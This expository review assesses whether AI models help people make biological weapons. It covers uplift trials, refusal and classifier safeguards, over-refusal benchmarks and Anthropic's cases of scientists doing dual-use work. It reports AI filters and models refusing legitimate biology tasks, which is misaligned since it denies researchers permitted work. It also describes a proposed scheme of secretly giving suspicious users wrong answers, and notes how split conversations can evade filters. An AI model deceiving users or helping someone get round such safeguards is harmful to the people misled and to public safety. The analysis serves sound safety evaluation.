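Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think such assessments understate the danger. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a RAND paper, they argued that people can put much of the supposedly tacit knowledge into words. They judged that three 2024 models could already guide a user accurately through a complex and dangerous procedure. They also pointed to people who had mastered difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for a 2011 attack.

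These examples show that written instructions can help a determined amateur a great deal, but making explosives is a different skill from growing viruses. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough biology to ask the models good questions, and they did not have a novice try the answers in a laboratory.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio distinguish tacit skills that are easy to learn from those that are not. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it. How much the barrier limits misuse then depends largely on how often a novice would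 meet an unfamiliar failure, which is hard to find out without putting novices in a laboratory.

### Plans on paper

In the early trials, participants wrote plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others could also use one of two AI models. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, and all the plans had serious flaws. The models had safeguards, so refusals sometimes hindered the participants.

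OpenAI's trial of the same year enrolled 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the overall effect as mild at most.

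Newer models made a larger difference. In trials that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures, though a plan that scores well can still fail in practice.

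In 2026, the AI developer Reflection ran a much weaker planning trial, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A few novices spent five hours with either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But no group used the internet alone, so the trial could not measure how much the models helped beyond internet access. The sample was also too small for a statistically significant result, and one participant's score was very different from the rest. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

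### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported a more demanding test of what novices can do at a computer. The test used eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background spent two months on the written questions, alternating between AI and ordinary web search. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those using AI could consult several models and compare the answers.

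Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with web search alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about 5% with web search alone and just over 17% with AI, or about 3.5 times as high. This is a large uplift, but the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

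On the virology test that SecureBio later gave GPT-5.5, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so comparing novices with and without AI is fairer than comparing novices with experts.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so participants may have lacked the knowledge to verify answers well. Even when novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, and trusting a wrong answer in a laboratory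 could ruin weeks of work.

AI did not help with one long virology exercise, on which novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because participants did not have to find the right source. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

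The study has other limits. Ten people answered all the written questions, so the results may depend heavily on who they were. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. About 90% of those with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Early laboratory trials were very small. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people attempt basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift from Claude, but all participants did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people thought.

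*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a similar pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues asked them to carry out a common procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without AI as three, although the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

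Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the participants' success does not show what they could have done alone. While preparing the trial, the researchers tried a chatbot that could see and speak, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks used relatively safe materials to imitate stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff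 assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ statistically significantly on any single task in the full comparison either. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

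Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The most likely effect was a modest increase in the success rate, but the data were also compatible with a small decrease or with more than a doubling. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more successes.

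The researchers designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

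The finding surprised most forecasters. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

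The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. They expected to roughly double their estimate if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, so they apparently saw laboratory skill as only one part of the risk.

The trial does not fully support either side of the argument about hands-on skill. Five people with almost no experience and no AI completed the central tasks in eight weeks, so a lack of tacit knowledge did not stop everyone. But the AI group did no better, so access to an expert-level model did not make the work easy. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so "novice" may be a slightly misleading description.

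### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Physical skill explains part of the gap. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a movement should look. Participants also missed chances to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

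The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of one of the tasks by SecureBio and RAND. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

Participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the unworkable plans to mistakes by the models. The 41% may overestimate novices' practical skill, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis shows that poor laboratory technique cannot explain all the failures.

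It also makes the age of the models more important. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The forecasters had expected only a small change, but they made their predictions before the reanalysis appeared. Their median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

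OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss the untidy parts of laboratory work, such as failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's new benchmark has 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another recent test, in which a model tries to carry out a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. Such tests are closer to real work, but a simulation does not require anyone to handle a sample.

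Harmless substitute tasks can make a real attempt look easier or harder than it would be. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not require them to join the stages into one project. A real attempt would be harder in all these ways. But someone determined to cause harm might spend a year on it instead of the trial's eight weeks, learn to use AI better, or recruit a friend with experience.

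The trials also leave the premise about materials and equipment largely untested. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, but did not have to buy anything, explain an order to a supplier or set up a laboratory. Falling prices make the premise more plausible, but do not show that an untrained person could get everything needed without attracting attention.

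### People who already have training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial provides a weak hint of this, since the experts' accuracy rose more than the students'. But in Lee and colleagues' tests of biological software, adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve an agent's work, so even an expert may struggle to know what information the agent needs.

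In April 2026, Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons wrote plans for a difficult virology project. Those with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not consider any plan fully viable.

*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the even older Opus 4.5. Newer models therefore did not always produce better plans. Because one critical failure may be enough to stop a real project, reducing the number from six to four may add little to the chance of success unless the person can find and correct the remaining errors.

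In a separate Anthropic trial about a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both workable and greatly improved by the model. *CB Threat Models*, from the same unofficial summary, reports that the model tended to make plans too complicated and could not reliably distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones. An experienced biologist may be able to correct these problems, which a novice may not notice.

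Anthropic became more concerned as its models improved. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September judgement and found that the judgement depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its advice lacking.

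Three biologists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. The model often answered risky questions with general ideas but withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model could help novices, but that experienced people could still use the general advice to identify obstacles and choose a direction for research. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

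The most important missing experiment is a laboratory trial with specialists. Public trials have tested novices in laboratories and specialists on paper, but none has measured how much AI helps specialists do the physical work. A member of Hong's team argued in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that researchers should start piloting such studies now. The researcher warned that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to create something new. Research with possible harmful uses also needs closer supervision.

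Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. A trial with experienced people might also need fewer participants, because more of them would succeed. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 90 people per group to detect an increase in the success rate from 50% to 70%, but more than 300 per group to detect a doubling of the 6.6% rate in Hong's control group.

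A practical first step would be to repeat Hong's tasks with current models and include biology students who have spent a year or two in a laboratory. If the students gained much more than the novices, that would suggest that the ability to question and correct a model is an important part of uplift. But skilled people may already do familiar tasks so well that AI can help them only a little. Testing whether AI lets experts do something they could not do before would require a harder task that is unfamiliar to them but harmless if they succeed.

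## Refusals and filters

Several of these trials used models without their usual safeguards to find out how much help the models could give. Ordinary users get less help from a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers on requests and answers, and review suspicious conversations afterwards. A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks text in forbidden categories.

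### From request to review

Before releasing a model, developers write sample requests with the responses they want, including some refusals, and train the model to imitate them. Then people, or an AI system following written principles, compare pairs of responses, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. A trained model has the whole conversation available when it responds, so it can use context that a keyword search would miss. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) points out that such training changes how a model behaves without removing its capabilities. The training sometimes fails, and people who download a model can undo it.

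A request classifier checks the user's message before the model receives it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that with Claude Fable 5, the system either refused a flagged request or passed it to a weaker model, so the request never reached Fable 5. A request classifier can prevent a dangerous answer from being written, but it has only the question to go on, and a vague question can lead to a harmless answer or a dangerous one.

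An answer classifier checks what the model writes and can block it before it reaches the user. It may catch dangerous details in the answer to an innocent question. But it reads only the answer, and one such as "yes, the second one" means nothing without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads both together. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

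Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. An AI system generates sample conversations from the rules, and the classifier learns from those. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rules need to describe permitted content as well as forbidden content. Otherwise the classifier tends to block harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

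Reviewing conversations afterward cannot stop a user from receiving an answer, but it gives software or staff more time and lets them compare several conversations, which may reveal a pattern that no single message shows.

Developers combine these layers because each misses different requests. Suppose refusal training stops 80% of dangerous requests and classifiers stop 95%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of dangerous requests get through both. If every request that gets past the classifiers also gets past the training, 5% get through, and the training adds no protection. The Forum therefore recommends layers whose weaknesses are unrelated. Combining layers can also block more harmless requests. If each layer wrongly stops a different 0.5% of them, together they stop 1%.

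The Forum's taxonomy covers more than these layers. It sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five groups by what they do:

| Function | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Removing hazardous material from the training data | Useful biology may go with it, and the model may infer what is missing |
| Aligning behaviour | Refusal training | The underlying ability remains |
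| Detecting and intervening | Classifiers, review of conversations | They block some legitimate questions |
| Controlling access | Checking users' identities | Checks cause delay and raise privacy concerns |
| Supporting outside defences | Helping DNA suppliers screen orders | Other organisations have to act |

The taxonomy also divides safeguards into those inside the model, those in the system around it and those in wider society. In July 2025, refusal training and automatic monitoring of requests and answers were the only listed techniques in every member company's safety framework.

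### The nuclear classifier

A company may need to filter conversations about a subject whose most dangerous details it is not allowed to know. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology that it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the aim is to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

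NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs they were able to share, which Anthropic used to build a classifier. The agency couldn't hand over classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

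Those percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none in a sample that small, so the perfect score doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of that size.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. It flagged some that were only about current events in the Middle East. Software that summarised flagged conversations in groups correctly identified these as harmless, because it had more context. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Biology is harder to filter, because dangerous and legitimate questions overlap much more.

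### A million conversations

Suppose people have a million conversations with a model about biology, and ten of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block nine or ten malicious conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked conversation in 530 is malicious, because harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and the voice-clone detector described earlier has it too.

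A developer can make the filter stricter by lowering the level of suspicion at which it blocks a conversation. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of malicious conversations but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Per million conversations, it blocks on average 0.4 more malicious ones and 45,000 more harmless ones than the looser setting, or about 112,500 additional harmless conversations for each additional malicious one.

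Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the malicious conversation could lead to. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes of someone's time, and an hour is worth $50, then 112,500 wrong blocks cost about $940,000. That would be far too much to pay to prevent a $10,000 fraud. It would be worth paying to prevent a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but not a one-in-ten-million chance. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so two careful developers could reasonably choose very different settings.

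The best setting also depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. A first check can flag many harmless conversations if a flag only triggers a better check. Suppose the first check flags 99% of malicious conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and a more accurate classifier then examines the roughly 50,000 flagged conversations. If the second classifier blocks 96% of the malicious conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the system still stops nine or ten malicious conversations but blocks only about 500 harmless ones.

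Anthropic has adopted a two-stage system of this kind. The first stage needs little extra computing because it reuses numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer. Anthropic's earlier classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds only about 1% to computing costs. Refusal rates for harmless biology requests are probably higher, since much of what people ask Claude is unrelated to any forbidden subject.

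A flag can also lead to a milder response than a refusal, such as an answer from a weaker model. The Frontier Model Forum lists a more troubling, experimental option: secretly giving a suspicious user slow, useless or wrong answers. The user then does not know to try something else, whereas open refusals may encourage malicious users to change their approach and make misuse less visible. But with the filter above, the system would deceive more than 500 honest people for every malicious one. Honest researchers can look elsewhere after a refusal, but they may act on a wrong answer.

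### What filters cost biologists

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous questions about biology and answer harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. Of these, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the researchers think models should withhold from almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that, in their view, models should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects. The researchers put every question to each of 52 models ten times and had three other models judge whether each response contained the requested information.

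The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate for both kinds of question. It refused nearly 24% of the harmless ones, mostly ones close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off between safety and usefulness "real but bounded".

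Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provides some evidence for this view. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate for dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. In November, Reflection reported a similar balance for its Beam model, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions and responded appropriately to 97.2% of the harmless ones. But two of the four models that SecureBio retested in July refused considerably fewer dangerous questions than in May, so a published result may be out of date within weeks.

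BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is accurate or would help anyone do harm. It also uses single questions, while much scientific work with AI now involves agents that carry out long tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. In one, the agent had to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. It also included 46 fictional tasks containing a hazard that their wording did not reveal.

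The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the company's filter, before the model had considered the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

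Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to alarming words rather than to the biology. Legitimate work fared worse partly because the routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the team had deliberately kept obvious warning signs out of the hazardous ones. The results show that a biologist with a legitimate project may be unable to use some of these systems for much of it, but given this design, they do not show that filters generally block legitimate requests more often than explicitly dangerous ones.

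BioTIER found much less over-refusal than BioSecBench-Refusal, probably because the benchmarks differ in which tasks they count as acceptable and in how long the tasks are. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and BioTIER might reserve some of them for verified scientists. Length matters because a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If a filter has a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each step, independently of the others, a 20-step task has a 33% chance of failing.

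Working biologists have complained too. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer on the BioSecBench-Refusal team, calls using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 a daily "frustration". A doctoral student in immunology described being "limited for half of my work" in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions.

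Satisfied users have little reason to post on a forum, so complaints can't show how common the problem is. Nobody has published a good estimate of the research lost. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly get in the way of legitimate research.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic does not dispute that its filters have blocked harmless work. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged the model could significantly help a malicious user, and it did not yet have a filter precise enough to separate dangerous questions from the rest. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

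The company also argues that the boundary is hard to draw. Scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic therefore includes a safety margin of questions that are very likely harmless but too similar to dangerous ones for its classifier to tell apart reliably.

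Anthropic narrowed that margin in August 2026 by rewriting the classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology questions then triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often, so most of the earlier switches were unnecessary by its own later standard. The change mainly helps patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

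A good defence of a temporary block is that biologists could still use the weaker model, so they were no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. The defence gets weaker the longer the block lasts, especially if researchers come to depend on abilities that only the strongest models have. Anthropic did not say what share of dangerous requests the narrower classifier catches, so outsiders cannot judge whether narrowing it reduced safety, or by how much.

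### A minimum standard

A safeguard that works well on ordinary questions may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that protection varied greatly among companies and subjects. It proposes a minimum standard for frontier models, covering cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, including explosives. To meet it, a model must withstand a defined set of common attacks, so that no known or easily found variant of these attacks reliably gets practical help.

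*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the standard "a shared floor", based on defences that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues recommend several separate safeguards, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. They plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. A developer that fails the standard has not matched what its competitors already do, though a model that meets it may still be insecure.

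A minimum standard of this kind is easier to agree on than a full definition of safety, and a company would find it hard to argue that a defence is impossible when a competitor has published it. But the standard sets no limit on over-refusal, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part.

### Better filters and better tests

Some models' refusals match the actual danger much more closely than others'. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared how Claude models responded to toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. This difference suggests that developers can still reduce over-refusal considerably with only a small loss of caution.

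Letting a model examine the biology before the system decides might improve refusals. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and it is uncertain because company filters blocked so many tasks that they left few judgements by the models themselves. Matched questions could also help developers find where a filter goes wrong. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three questions with the same framing but different levels of risk, so a difference in refusals within a set probably reflects the risk rather than the phrasing.

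Tests should score caution and usefulness together, since a model can get a perfect caution score by refusing every request and a perfect usefulness score by refusing none. Scale Labs publishes both a risk score and an over-refusal score, but ranks models by risk. RefusalBench uses Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

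Youden's J gives equal weight to answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones, so models with similar scores can behave very differently. On BioTIER's questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the updated Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have a J of roughly 0.7, but Sonnet answered about 4% of the dangerous questions and Gemini about 27%, while Sonnet refused far more of the harmless ones. A developer worried about a catastrophe and a teacher preparing a biology class would weigh these errors very differently, so publishing both rates is more useful than publishing J alone.

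*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies evaluate their safeguards on shared benchmarks and give separate results for each type of biological risk. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in different products.

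Filters may also improve if they judge whole conversations. Anthropic says in its September 2026 threat report, quoted by Common Dreams, that skilled actors can get help through exchanges that each look beneficial but together show "clear warning signs". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that already judge each answer in the context of the conversation so far. To look across several conversations, a company must store them. Users of Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would store their requests and the answers for 30 days.

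More context could greatly reduce false alarms. In the example of a million conversations, a conversation flagged once has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. A second, independent warning sign of the same strength would raise that to about 27%, and a third to nearly 99%. But warning signs are often not independent. A virologist may trigger the same filter every day for the same innocent reason, in which case the hundredth flag adds little evidence to the first. Even a complete record of that person's questions may not show how they intend to use the answers.

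## Unreadable intent and the case for trusted access

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude for biology that could lead to treatments or to weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk.

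### The five cases

One researcher's stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Claude helped build a catalogue of natural toxins, along with software that proposed new molecules based on them. The aim was believable, because many medicines began as poisons. But the catalogue could also help someone who wanted a harmful molecule, and some of the toxins in it were related to ones under export control. The project was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had already raised concerns about this kind of work.

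Another case began with a grant application for research on a virus. The results could help someone develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. The application implied that the scientists were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Armies have ordinary reasons to study infectious diseases, which have often killed more soldiers than fighting has. Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. That could mean that the scientists were hiding something or that the results were less alarming.

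In a third case, a researcher at an apparently credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that might cause a pandemic. Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also create a dangerous strain. The researcher took steps to stay anonymous. This is weak evidence of bad intentions, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the researcher's country, so an honest scientist there would also have to hide their identity to use it.

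Anthropic also found an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The stated aim was benign, but the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

The last researcher was redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. While writing quarterly progress reports with Claude, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of some materials vague. Scientists sometimes do this to protect a patent or keep a discovery from competitors, but someone hiding a weapons programme would also have reason to do it.

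Anthropic's filters blocked the grant application that involved the military institute, although Claude later helped edit some of the project's documents. They also limited the anonymous researcher to Claude's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help. The filters let through the application with the benign aim and most of the work on both toxin projects. The toxin work got through by design, because the filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds.

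Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely use Claude in secret for dual-use work, not that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. The cases support that modest conclusion, but all five involve people who broke Anthropic's rules on location. They provide little evidence about permitted customers, some of whom may be doing similar research openly.

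### The argument for verifying users

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably read a person's intent from a technical request.
2. A filter has only the content of the conversation to go on.
3. A filter therefore cannot allow the good uses of dual-use knowledge and also prevent the bad ones.
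4. Developers should therefore give the strongest abilities only to users they have verified.

The claim that intent is unreadable is most convincing for skilled people. Someone who announces a plan to poison a city is easy to catch, and Anthropic treats such openness as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated. A scientist, however, may not know what the work is for. Most of the researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. The others would have passed even a perfect lie detector test, because they did not know the purpose of their work.

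A developer may have more than the content to go on, even if its filter does not. Anthropic's investigators could also see how accounts were connected, where users seemed to be and what they had asked over time. After the filter blocked the grant application, they used this information to find a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military ties.

More context does not always reveal intent, as the anonymous researcher's case shows. Anthropic could work out from thousands of messages what the research was about, how far it had got, and that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory. It still could not tell what the research was for. The added context mostly clarified the work itself, which was compatible with either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

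Context can still change the odds. Suppose one in 1,000 researchers in state programmes works on weapons, and these researchers are five times as likely as the others to ask for vague descriptions. Such a request then raises the chance that a researcher works on weapons from 0.1% to about 0.5%. That may justify a closer look, but it is far too weak to support an accusation. Context also helps only if the messages come from one person. If a dozen strangers share an account, its history can't be attributed to any one of them. This is a stronger argument for verification than the limits of filters.

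A filter can allow the benefit and prevent the harm unless the two overlap almost completely. Filters can work well for nuclear weapons, where the overlap is much smaller. Even in biology, a filter can block the most dangerous material for everyone, whatever their reasons, and allow most of the rest, but honest specialists who need the blocked material then lose access to it.

The last step in Anthropic's argument depends on the unstated premise that verification adds something the conversation lacks. Verification establishes who a person is and who will answer for them, but not what they want. The people in these cases were real scientists, so a check of that alone might well have admitted several of them, though they would have failed a check of their location.

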